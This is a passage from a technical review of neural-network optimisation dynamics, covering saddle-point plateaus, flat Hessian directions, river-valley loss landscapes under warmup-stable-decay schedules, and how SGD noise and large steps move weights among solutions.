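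## Theories of why training proceeds in stages

For a few simple networks, researchers can derive the stages of training from the equations that describe it. In most of these derivations, the slow stages come from saddle points rather than from a growing number of flat directions.

The theory mostly uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so one unit of time is 100 steps at η = 0.01.

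### Why training lingers near a saddle

At a saddle the slope is zero, but there is still a way down. Suppose the curvature along it is −s. At a distance x from the saddle, the slope that drives the weights away is only sx, so weights that start very close move very slowly. Their distance grows as e^(st), and growing from x₀ to 1 takes

T = (1/s) ln(1/x₀)

With s = 1 and x₀ = 0.001, T is about 6.9. Making x₀ a thousand times smaller only doubles T, and so does halving s. The loss barely changes for most of this time. After two thirds of T, x has grown a hundredfold, to 0.1, but the loss has fallen by only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

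A network with two layers of weights and no biases usually has a saddle where every weight is zero. If its random starting weights are tiny, it begins training very close to that saddle.

### A network that learns two patterns

Take a linear network with one hidden layer and two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with an average square of 1. The correct outputs are 3x₁ and x₂. Let m₁ and m₂ be how much of each pattern the network has learned, so that the loss is ½[(3 − m₁)² + (1 − m₂)²]. If the starting weights line up with the two patterns, each m follows

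dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

where s is 3 for the first pattern and 1 for the second. This is the two-layer case of an equation for deep linear networks in *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026). With both patterns starting at 10⁻⁶, it gives:

| Time | m₁ (target 3) | m₂ (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
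| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss stays near 5, drops, stays near 0.5 and drops again. During the middle plateau, between times 3 and 5, the second pattern grows more than fiftyfold while the loss falls by about 6%. The network's outputs are then 3x₁ and almost zero, which is the best a network with a single hidden unit could do.

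### Small solutions inside larger networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) turn this observation into a general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They treat a layer as a sum of units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

A small network at a point where its gradient is zero can be enlarged without changing the function it computes or making the gradient nonzero. One way is to add a unit whose weights are all zero, so that it outputs zero. Changing the new unit's incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weights are zero, and changing its outgoing weights has no effect while it outputs zero. Another way is to copy an existing unit and split its outgoing weights between the two copies. Fukumizu and Amari described both constructions in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues added larger families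 for ReLU and linear units.

A minimum of the small network can become a saddle of the larger one, because the extra unit may add a direction in which the loss decreases. In deep linear networks, this always happens when the larger network can still improve. It also happens in other networks under mild conditions.

Paths also connect these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. A network with 50 units, 49 of them at zero, therefore trains exactly like a one-unit network. Zhang and colleagues call such a set of weights an invariant manifold, because gradient flow that starts in the set never leaves it. In each stage, the weights slowly leave a saddle that uses h units during the plateau, then approach one that uses h + 1 units during the drop.

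Real training starts near these paths rather than exactly on them. It stays near them only if some weights grow much faster than others, and Zhang and colleagues find two ways this can happen.

Linear networks learn stronger patterns in the data faster, because the weights along a pattern of strength s grow with training time t as e^(st) in every hidden unit. In the two-pattern example, once the weights for the strong pattern have grown from 0.001 to 1, those for the weak pattern have reached only 0.01. All the hidden units then respond to nearly the same pattern, so together they act like one unit.

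In networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights, the random starting weights matter more. Growth resembles dv/dt = v², where large weights grow disproportionately fast. If two units start with weights of 0.0010 and 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, so an initial lead of 11% has grown to a factor of more than 100. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) add that the data-driven mechanism produces low-rank weights, while the mechanism driven by the starting weights produces sparse ones.

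Zhang and colleagues used simulations to check predictions that follow from this difference. Adding hidden units to a linear network barely changed its plateaus. Adding heads to a linear self-attention model shortened them, probably because the largest starting weights are closer together when there are more heads. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in the attention model.

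### What is proved and what is simulated

| Network | What a stage typically adds | Source of the head start | Support for the growth mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | One rank of the weight matrix | Data | Proof for early growth, simulations |
| Linear, convolutional | One filter | Data | Proof for early growth, simulations |
| ReLU, fully connected or convolutional | One kink or filter | Probably data | Simulations |
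| Quadratic | One neuron | Starting weights | Derivation for early growth, simulations |
| Linear self-attention | One attention head | Starting weights | Derivation for early growth, simulations |

The proofs that nested solutions and invariant manifolds exist also cover deep networks and ordinary attention layers, but they don't show that training visits the saddles one after another. Other researchers have proved the full sequence from small random weights only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. For the networks in the table, the evidence for the later stages comes from heuristic arguments and simulations.

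In some of those simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell apart real images of two handwritten digits. The loss dropped twice, each time as the rank of the first-layer weight matrix increased by one. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the strength governing that plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 1.38 for 3 and 5. However, the starting weights were typically about 10⁻⁶ in size, far smaller than a common default of about 0.04 for a layer with 784 inputs.

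The account also fails for some activation functions, such as tanh. A tanh unit is almost linear while its weights are small, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one, and the weights of all its units become proportional. But they don't stay proportional as they grow, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle, and the theory makes no prediction after the first drop in the loss.

### Plateau, descent and a second plateau

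Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) get somewhat further in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* for very wide two-layer networks with tanh-like units. The networks have m hidden units and starting weights of typical size m^(−α), where α is above ½. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the target has a linear part that the network can learn first.

They prove that the loss barely changes at first, while the weights line up with the linear part of the target. The loss then falls as the network learns that part. The fraction learned, K, approximately follows dK/dt = 2K(1 − K), the same equation as the second pattern in the example above. The descent ends at about time (α − ½) ln m. For α = 1, that is about 3.5 with 1,000 units and 6.9 with a million. In experiments, the time rose in proportion to ln m, as predicted, even at widths around 1,000.

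A second plateau follows, and Chen and colleagues prove that it lasts much longer than the stages before it. Once K is close to 1, the main terms of the gradient cancel, leaving only small terms that come mostly from the slight bend in the activation function. This is a mixed case, since the network is close to a point of zero gradient and any way down from it is very gentle. Chen and colleagues offer experiments and a heuristic argument, but no proof, that the plateau ends with the aligned weights separating again.

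This theorem is consistent with the warning about tanh networks. In the limit of large width, each unit's weights stay small throughout the first descent, so the units remain almost linear. The theorem covers only that descent and the plateau after it.

### Accuracy that rises, falls and recovers

A network's accuracy can change a lot while its loss stays nearly flat. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Gusev and colleagues found that, with small starting weights, accuracy often rises quickly while the loss is still flat, then drops, and recovers only much later. They call this pattern an accuracy well. It appeared on both training and test images, in deep linear networks, ReLU networks trained on MNIST and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

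In a two-layer linear network, the average learned strength of a pattern is at first proportional to sinh(2st), where s is the pattern's true strength and t is training time. For small t this is close to 2st, so patterns of strengths 3 and 1 appear in the correct ratio of 3 to 1. The scores are tiny, but with enough hidden units their order is already right. The ratio then grows to about 56 at time 1 and 3,000 at time 2. Only the strongest pattern still has much influence, so the network can misclassify examples that depend on weaker patterns. Accuracy recovers when the weaker patterns catch up.

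The most extreme proven case is a network that memorises a table that assigns each input a random output. An output shared by four inputs has strength 2, and an output with only one has strength 1. As the strongest patterns come to dominate, the random errors that grow with them swamp the weaker patterns. In the limit of vanishing starting weights and a very large table, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and eventually returns to 100%. The recovery requires the hidden layer to be wider than about 0.63 times the number of inputs. If every output has exactly one input, all the strengths are equal and the two-layer network has no well.

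Gusev and colleagues call the low point a "degeneracy bottleneck", but they mean that the predictions rely on too few patterns, not that the loss is flat in many directions. Their result matters here mainly because it shows that stage boundaries can depend on the metric used. The loss has one plateau over a period in which accuracy has both a rise and a fall. In *Comparing Dynamics*, accuracy stayed about constant during the early loss plateaus. Those networks may have started from larger weights, which tend to remove the well.

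### Learning that starts with a negative eigenvalue

The saddles described so far arise from the network's structure. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a case in which whether a descent direction appears depends on the amount of data. Suppose the target is y = z², where z measures how far an input extends along one hidden direction. Inputs with z = 2 and z = −2 have the same y, so their contributions to the average of yz cancel. Early gradients therefore carry almost no information about the hidden direction.

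Montanari and Wang prove that a network can't find such a direction in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the number of examples per input dimension exceeds a threshold, the Hessian after this first phase has negative outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors partly point along the hidden direction. The weights can then move along these eigenvectors and start to learn it. For a single neuron learning z², the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, which matched simulations well, though the best known method needs only 0.5.

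The escape time can be calculated as for any other saddle. In 5,000 dimensions, a random starting direction overlaps with the hidden one by about 1/√5,000 = 0.014. This overlap takes roughly 43 units of time to approach 1 if the negative curvature is −0.1, and roughly 430 if it is −0.01. As the amount of data falls towards the threshold, the eigenvalue gets closer to the bulk, so learning takes longer. This delay can cause grokking. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high, and the neuron aligned with the hidden direction only later.

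Their proof covers the Hessian during a fixed number of steps. The claim that the Hessian's negative eigenvalues drive later learning rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

### Do flat directions multiply in these models?

They do in the two-pattern network. With 50 hidden units, this network has 200 weights, and one can work out the Hessian at each point where training pauses.

| Point in training | Negative eigenvalues | Zero eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues |
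|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First pattern learned | 49 | 99 | 52 |
| Both patterns learned | 0 | 196 | 4 |

At the start, any hidden unit could lower the loss by helping with either pattern. Once the network has learned the first pattern, changes in how the spare units respond to it don't affect the loss to second order, so those directions become flat. This is the mechanism from the earlier analysis of the Hessian's residual part, in which directions lose curvature as the errors shrink.

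But the length of the middle plateau depends on the strength of the second pattern and the size of its starting weights. The flat directions don't cause the slowdown. Doubling the number of hidden units would roughly double the number of flat directions but leave the equation for m₂ unchanged. This agrees with the simulations in which extra width barely changed the plateaus of linear networks.

Quadratic networks have similar plateaus, but their number of flat directions falls during training instead of rising. When all the weights are zero, the lowest-order terms in the loss that depend on them are cubic, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the number of flat directions is at its maximum. Each unit that becomes active then adds some curvature, while idle units keep their zero eigenvalues. Since the same kind of staircase can appear whether the number of flat directions rises or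 falls, that number can't be what produces the staircase.

Montanari and Wang's transition involves a few outlying eigenvalues and gives no reason to expect more eigenvalues near zero. It does show how a nearly flat escape direction can slow training, but this requires only one such direction.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study much wider networks, and their work is closer to the glass literature. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, they derive equations for quadratic networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Their main long-run results assume that the dynamics settle into a steady state. They also derive equations from an ageing ansatz, which assumes a particular form for the slow dynamics at late times. This ansatz can describe ageing, but it is not evidence that flat directions become more numerous.

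Many of the flat directions in these networks come from a symmetry in which rotating the hidden units' weights into one another leaves the output unchanged. A network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units has 5,000 weights and 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 independent rotations. This number is the same at almost every point of training. Weight decay doesn't remove these flat directions, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights.

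Martin and colleagues' results do support another part of the 2018 account. Above a certain width, gradient flow reaches the lowest possible regularised loss, while narrower networks can get trapped at a higher one. This difference resembles the easy and hard phases in *Comparing Dynamics*, although it does little to explain why the easy phase slows down.

### When the stages disappear

These plateaus occur only when training starts close to an invariant manifold that uses too few units. If both patterns in the example start at 0.5 instead of 10⁻⁶, the loss falls from 3.25 to 0.21 by time 0.5 and to 0.008 by time 1, with no plateau. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the plateaus shortened gradually as they increased the starting weights.

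With large random starting weights, a wide network can behave almost as if its outputs were a linear function of its weights. The loss then decays smoothly and exponentially along each direction, as in the fixed bowl, and training slows down because some directions were flat from the start. Changing only the starting weights can therefore change the reason training is slow.

Plateaus depend on more than the size of the initial weights. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random change added. The loss fell exponentially at first and reached a plateau only later, because these networks started far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. Networks that need only one unit, such as linear networks with a single output, have no intermediate plateaus.

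Standard starting weights are not vanishingly small, nor are they always large enough for the loss to behave like a fixed bowl, and the theory is least certain between these extremes. The saddle account also predicts that networks keep adding units, so it is a better fit for the stages in which the LLC of small transformers rose than for those in which it fell.

### Telling a saddle from a flat valley floor

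The gradient is small and the loss hardly changes both near a saddle and on a flat valley floor, but the weights speed up as they leave a saddle. In the two-pattern example, if the two layers contribute equally, each weight for the second pattern grows from 0.055 to 0.147 between times 4 and 5, and then to 0.374 by time 6, a move about 2.5 times as long. On a valley floor that slopes gently towards a minimum, each move would instead be shorter than the last.

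Displacement curves could in principle detect this. During a single escape, the weights cover a given distance sooner at later waiting times, which is the opposite of ageing. The networks in *Comparing Dynamics* aged throughout their descent, so one long escape can't explain the ageing, but a series of escapes might. If each remaining pattern is weaker than the last, each plateau lasts longer, and measurements spaced further apart than the length of a plateau would show an overall slowdown. With enough patterns, the drops would also merge into a smooth curve. Ruling this out would require waiting times spaced more closely than the length of a plateau.

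A more direct test of whether a plateau is a saddle or a flat floor would use the Hessian and then perturb the weights. During a slow stretch, a researcher would find the most negative eigenvalue and its eigenvector, then check whether the weights later move along that eigenvector at an exponentially growing rate. A negative eigenvalue alone is not enough, since Cai and colleagues found slightly negative curvature throughout language-model training. The researcher would then copy the network and push the copy slightly further in the direction the original is already escaping. This small push should end the plateau early near a saddle but make little difference on a flat floor. In the two-pattern example, making the second pattern's weights ten times larger at time 4 would bring the second drop forward by about 2.5 units of time.

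The weaker a direction's negative curvature, the harder it is to distinguish from a flat direction. At a learning rate of 0.01, displacement along a direction with curvature −0.001 takes about 100,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, so the direction would look flat in a shorter run. A count of flat directions therefore needs a curvature threshold on each side of zero, and the run must be long enough to show whether training makes progress along directions with curvature just below zero.

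## Theories of movement along flat directions

Along a flat direction, the weights can slide down a gentle slope, wander at random, or drift towards places where other directions are less steep. Low curvature alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Several theories describe these movements and how the learning rate and batch noise control them.

### A river between steep sides

Many developers train language models with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant between a short warmup and a quick final decay. They can extend the constant stage indefinitely and start the decay whenever they want a finished model. During the constant stage, the loss stays higher than it would under the common cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. The loss then drops sharply during the decay and often ends up lower than with the cosine schedule.

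*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a loss landscape shaped like a river valley. The river is a curve through weight space on which the gradient points along the Hessian's flattest direction, and the loss rises steeply on either side. The loss keeps falling slowly along the river, so training can make progress there, whereas the loss is constant along an exactly flat direction. Counting near-zero Hessian eigenvalues doesn't distinguish the two.

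A loss with two weights shows how the learning rate affects this progress:

L = 1 + 5x² − 0.01y

The curvature is 10 across the river and zero along it, and each unit of distance downstream lowers the loss by 0.01. Suppose batch noise with variance 1 affects only the gradient along x. Each step then moves y forward by 0.01η, which lowers the loss by 0.0001η. The bouncing along x adds η/(4 − 20η) to the loss on average. The table compares two runs that start on the river with a loss of 1.

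| | η = 0.01 throughout | η = 0.1, cut to 0.01 after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the river at step 4,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 |
| Loss added by bouncing at step 4,000 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Total loss at step 4,000 | 0.999 | 1.010 |
| Total loss at step 4,050 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

At step 4,000, the run with the high learning rate has travelled ten times as far along the flat direction as the other run, but its loss does not yet reflect this. Fifty steps after the learning rate is cut, the bouncing has died down and the loss is much lower. The run made almost all of this progress before the cut.

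Wen and colleagues prove similar results for more general valleys. Without noise, the weights approach the river and then follow it closely. In k steps at a learning rate of η, they move about as far as gradient flow would in time ηk. With noise, the expected loss is the height of the river plus a bouncing term proportional to η, which for small η is twice the size of the one calculated above. If the learning rate then decays at a suitable speed, the bouncing term shrinks in proportion to the learning rate while the weights keep moving downstream.

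The proofs require a single flat direction that turns slowly, with a clear gap between its curvature and that of every other direction. The results with noise also require a straight river with no noise along it. But in the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured, the eigenvalues formed a long tail with no gap between steep and flat directions. Wen and colleagues suggest that a river could have many dimensions, though they leave the proof for later. Their noiseless result also doesn't cover training at the edge of stability, because it requires very small steps. If the curvatures across the valley range from 1 to 100, the learning rate has to stay below about 0.00005, which is 1/400 of the stability limit.

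Noise along the river would make progress harder to see in displacement measurements. If this noise also had a variance of 1 in the example, it would scatter y by about 6.3 units over 4,000 steps at η = 0.1, while steady progress would move y by 4 units. Progress would exceed the scatter only after 10,000 steps. Weights that seem to be diffusing may therefore also be moving slowly downhill.

### Rivers that level out

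A river with a constant slope can make training slow but doesn't cause ageing, because the weights take the same time to cover a given distance at any point in the run. A river could explain the ageing in *Comparing Dynamics* only if its slope decreased downstream.

Wen and colleagues' explanation of the valley's origin suggests how this could happen. They use an artificial language in which each city has its own mix of residents' names. For each city, the curvatures at the minimum add up to 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. The sum is 0.9 if ten names are equally common, but only about 0.02 if 99% of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name. The valley's flat directions therefore come from predictable facts and its steep sides from unpredictable ones.

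To test this, they fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on sentences about the residents. Lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with less predictable names, though the correlation was modest (0.39). For the most predictable cities, a constant learning rate worked slightly better.

Predictable facts also provide the best theoretical case for the 2018 claim. Suppose the network should make a score z as large as possible, and gives the right answer a probability of q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logarithmic loss again has a slope of size 1 − q and a curvature of q(1 − q), which both shrink as q approaches 1. Starting from z = 0 with η = 0.1 gives:

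| Step | Curvature | Further steps to raise z by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | about 27 |
| 100 | 0.09 | about 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | about 17,000 |

The direction becomes flat during training, and movement along it slows down and ages. A network that learned thousands of such facts would gain thousands of flat directions. Even here, training slows because the slope shrinks. If the curvature disappeared while the slope stayed the same, the weights would keep moving at the same speed.

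### Evidence from language models

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and compared the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead decayed the learning rate over those last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the start of the decay to the end.

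The dip supports the idea that a high learning rate keeps the weights above the valley floor. It doesn't show that the floor slopes downwards or bends, because noisy training in a fixed bowl would produce the same dip. The midpoint between two random positions in a bowl tends to be closer to the minimum than the positions themselves.

*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports similar results beyond transformers and finds that sharpness tends to rise as the learning rate decays. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plots the loss over two directions taken from the training path and calls the result strong evidence for a river valley. The valley is clear at the start of the decay and fainter later. However, two directions taken from the path show little about the rest of the landscape.

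Experiments that change the training steps are more informative. *AMUSE* (2026) summarizes experiments in which steps restricted to the few steepest directions did not reduce the loss enough, while steps restricted to the flat bulk remained effective. This fits the finding by Meterez and colleagues that most of the remaining loss in their language model lay in gently curved directions. These results are good evidence that training makes progress in flat directions, but they do not show whether such directions become more numerous.

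In the river picture, decaying the learning rate also carries the weights downstream, so training can continue without undoing the decay. Wen and colleagues used this idea to simplify the schedule by raising the learning rate again after each decay and continuing from the decayed model. With models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, they compared the loss after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens with that of separate cosine runs planned for those lengths. The single run's loss was never more than 0.006 higher.

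Another of their results is harder to explain with a single river. They trained a 600-million-weight model with each schedule for 50 billion tokens, then trained both models for another 50 billion. The model that started with the cosine schedule ended up with a higher loss, whichever schedule it used in the second half. Yet the two schedules can produce similar losses after the first half. If there were a single river, two models with equal loss and little bouncing should be at the same point on it, and further training should improve them equally. Wen and colleagues suspect that spending too long at a low learning rate damages a model in a way the loss doesn't reflect.

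Averaging the weights also reduces bouncing. In the two-weight example at η = 0.1, averaging the last 100 positions cuts the loss caused by bouncing from 0.05 to 0.0005 without lowering the learning rate. *Through the River* (2025) uses the river-valley picture to explain why schedule-free training, which doesn't need a planned decay, works for language models. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) uses the same picture to predict that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate when the river is very flat and turns slowly. Its tests on artificial losses and language models agree with this prediction.

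*ScheduleFree+* (2026) questions whether a winding river is needed. It cites work that uses theory for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped or straight everywhere, to predict the shape of the loss curve from bounds that depend on the learning rate schedule. The two-weight example also produces the sudden drop, even though its loss is convex and its river is straight, so the drop alone is not evidence of a complicated landscape. *ScheduleFree+* also found that a learning rate that falls in a straight line consistently beat warmup-stable-decay when both were tuned for the same length of run. The practical advantage of warmup-stable-decay is that nobody has to choose the length in advance.

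### Drift among equally good solutions

Weights can also move steadily along a direction with no slope if noise keeps them bouncing along another. The made-up loss ½yx², used earlier to explain self-stabilisation, is an example. At x = 0, y is an exactly flat direction, but bouncing along x pushes y down. Since y is the curvature along x, the weights drift towards less curved solutions.

With η = 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1 along x, the curvature takes about 9,200 steps to fall from 10 to 5. With η = 0.05, it takes about 48,000. When the learning rate is small, the drift per step is proportional to η², while the progress per step along a river is proportional to η. Without noise, weights that start at x = 0 never move.

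A river can have both a slope and a changing width. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x², where c is the height of the river and a is the curvature across it. For small steps and noise of variance σ² along x, averaging over the bouncing shows that the weights move along y as if the loss were

c(y) + (ησ²/4) ln a(y)

The second term pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses an effective landscape of this kind, and mentions the conjecture that valleys in language models become narrower as the loss falls. In that case, the push would oppose movement downstream. With a slope of 0.01, η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the weights would stop moving downstream on average wherever the curvature rose by more than 40% per unit of distance. Lowering the learning rate would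 set them moving again. Training can therefore stall without a barrier or any increase in the number of flat directions.

The drift lasts only as long as the noise does. Batch noise disappears once a network fits every training example exactly, unless noise is added to the labels. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) summarises results for SGD with such label noise. Under suitable assumptions, if training converges, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues ends up below a limit inversely proportional to the learning rate η. For other kinds of noise, the effect also depends on how the noise is spread over directions.

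### Drift from large steps alone

Large steps can cause the same drift without any noise, because they make the weights overshoot along the steepest direction. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, analyse this near the flattest zero-loss solutions. Their results rest on these assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error using the full dataset at every step, and there are more weights than output values to fit.
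- The network can fit the targets exactly, and small weight changes around any exact solution can adjust each output value independently. The solutions then form a smooth surface.
- On at least part of this surface, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second largest.
- The surface contains a set of locally flattest solutions, and sharpness rises roughly with the square of the distance from this set. If the weights start slightly away from the set along the steepest direction, training keeps them on that line.
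- A certain combination of the loss's third and fourth derivatives is positive on this set and has zero slope there. This allows a simple equation to describe the bouncing.

Under these assumptions, training near the set bounces along the steepest direction while moving along the surface towards lower sharpness. The length of each step along the surface is proportional to the square of the bounce's size. The outcome depends on the learning rate and on λ*, the sharpness of the flattest solutions.

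| Learning rate | Bouncing | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/λ* | Eventually dies out exponentially | Usually short of the flattest solutions |
| Equal to 2/λ* | Dies out as 1/√t | One of the flattest solutions |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Settles into a two-step cycle | Alternates around a flattest solution |

The first two rows differ because of their total drift. If each bounce is 0.9 times the size of the last, the squares of all the bounces add up to about 5.3 times the first square, so the drift soon ends. If the bounces shrink as 1/√t, their squares shrink as 1/t. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the drift can continue until it reaches the flattest solutions.

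MacDonald and Vidal prove that deep linear networks that factorise a matrix can satisfy the assumptions if their layers are wide enough and the target matrix has full rank and a single largest singular value. Simulations of a three-layer network with 2 × 2 matrices matched the predictions. The theory applies only near the flattest solutions. MacDonald and Vidal don't think it explains progressive sharpening, or the edge of stability before the network reaches those solutions.

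The drift reduces the sharpness but adds no exactly flat directions, because every solution on the surface has the same number of zero eigenvalues. Some nonzero eigenvalues could drop below a threshold as the weights move, but the analysis doesn't predict that.

Large steps can also change how much each part of a network contributes to the output. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies linear networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. With small steps, the pathway that starts slightly ahead takes over. In one example with two pathways of 20 layers, this solution has a sharpness of 20 and is stable only below η = 0.1. Splitting the contribution equally between the pathways reduces the sharpness to 10.7. At learning rates between 0.1 and about 0.19, one pathway still takes over at first, but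 the oscillations caused by the large steps then shift part of its contribution to the other until the sharpness falls to 2/η. Kim and Lee saw similar rebalancing in small tanh networks.

### Choosing a valley and staying there

The flattest solutions may lie in a different valley from the one the weights are in. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested when SGD settles on a valley. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At different points in the run, they copied the network and continued training the copy using the full dataset at each step. Without batch noise, each copy quickly descended into the valley below it.

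They then compared which test images the finished copies got wrong, and counted two copies as being in the same valley if they made mostly the same mistakes. Copies made early in the run could differ a great deal, but those made after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, were all similar. The freezing time usually came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

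Over 20 repeats, copies made later reached lower test loss and flatter places, until both measures began to level off around the freezing time. Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both increase the noise. With more noise, freezing came later (measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), and the final networks were further apart and in flatter places. Test accuracy hardly changed in this easy task.

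To explain the delay, the researchers built a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, and ran 2,000 simulations at each setting. The noise in the model is weaker in the flatter valley, so the weights escape from it less often and tend to end up there. More noise should weaken this preference. If the barrier between the valleys is 4 times the noise level in the sharp valley and 8 times the noise level in the flat one, about 99% of runs should be in the flat valley once hops in the two directions balance. Doubling the noise lowers this to about 91%. But the barrier grows during training, which strengthens the preference for the flat valley. Noisier runs keep hopping for longer, so they stop when the preference is stronger, and this more than offsets the weakening caused by the extra noise.

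The simulations show that this mechanism can work, but Yang and colleagues built the growing barrier and the flattening valleys into the model. The experiment also doesn't show that the real network crossed barriers. Early in training, the weights are still high above the valley floors, so noise could steer them towards a different valley without pushing them uphill. The freezing is better established because it agrees with the earlier nudging experiments.

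Their measure of flatness uses only the ten largest eigenvalues, so it doesn't count flat directions. Part of the increase in flatness comes from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

### A thousand runs from the same trained network

After a network has settled in a valley, noise still moves it around. To measure this movement, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, trained a network on MNIST with 386 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They then started 1,000 independent SGD runs from the trained weights and measured how far the runs spread apart along each Hessian eigenvector.

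The spread soon stopped growing along steep directions but kept growing along nearly flat ones throughout the measurements. The earlier calculation of diffusion in a single direction predicts this pattern, but it assumes that the noise is the same in steep and flat directions. Ignashin and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient noise was roughly proportional to the curvature, so the noise is much weaker along flat directions.

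Their formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the noise variance equals the curvature, all batches have the same Hessian, and η = 0.1. The variance between runs is then:

| Curvature | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

After 1,000 steps, the weights have spread less along the flat directions than along the steep one. Flat directions can still dominate the total displacement because there are so many of them. The late diffusion in *Comparing Dynamics* is harder to interpret because the total displacement can keep growing as flatter and flatter directions approach their limits, even if none is exactly flat. The 2018 correction for noise doesn't remove this effect, because it divides by a single average over all the weights.

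The title refers to a common approximation that treats SGD as continuous random motion. Along a steep direction with curvature λ, the actual spread is proportional to about 1/(2 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate, but the approximation replaces this factor with ½. With η = 0.01 and λ = 50, the approximation is 25% too low. In a language model with 6.6 million weights, Ignashin and colleagues found that it was about 23% too low at this learning rate.

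The language-model experiment used 50 runs and covered only the 20 steepest directions. The final spread was about the same in all 20, as predicted, but this is a weak test because their curvatures only ranged from 46.5 to 55.8. The evidence for continued spreading along flat directions comes from the 386-weight network and a small text model trained on a simplified Shakespeare task.

### When noise favours sharper solutions

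*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise can also push the weights towards sharper solutions. In its theory, which applies when the learning rate η is small, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared size of the batch gradient. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore tends towards those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch, which are not always the flattest.

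A network with two outputs shows the difference. Let s₁ and s₂ be the squared sensitivities of the outputs to the weights. Close to a solution, the Hessian's eigenvalues add up to s₁ + s₂ for squared error. If the labels for the outputs have noise variances v₁ and v₂, the gradient's variance is v₁s₁ + v₂s₂. Two made-up solutions compare as follows:

| Solution | s₁ | s₂ | Sum of eigenvalues | Gradient variance, v₁ = v₂ = 1 | Gradient variance, v₁ = 100 and v₂ = 1 |
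|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 505 |
| B | 1 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 125 |

When label noise is equal across outputs, SGD tends toward the flatter solution A. If the labels for the first output are much noisier, it tends toward the sharper solution B, whose first output is less sensitive.

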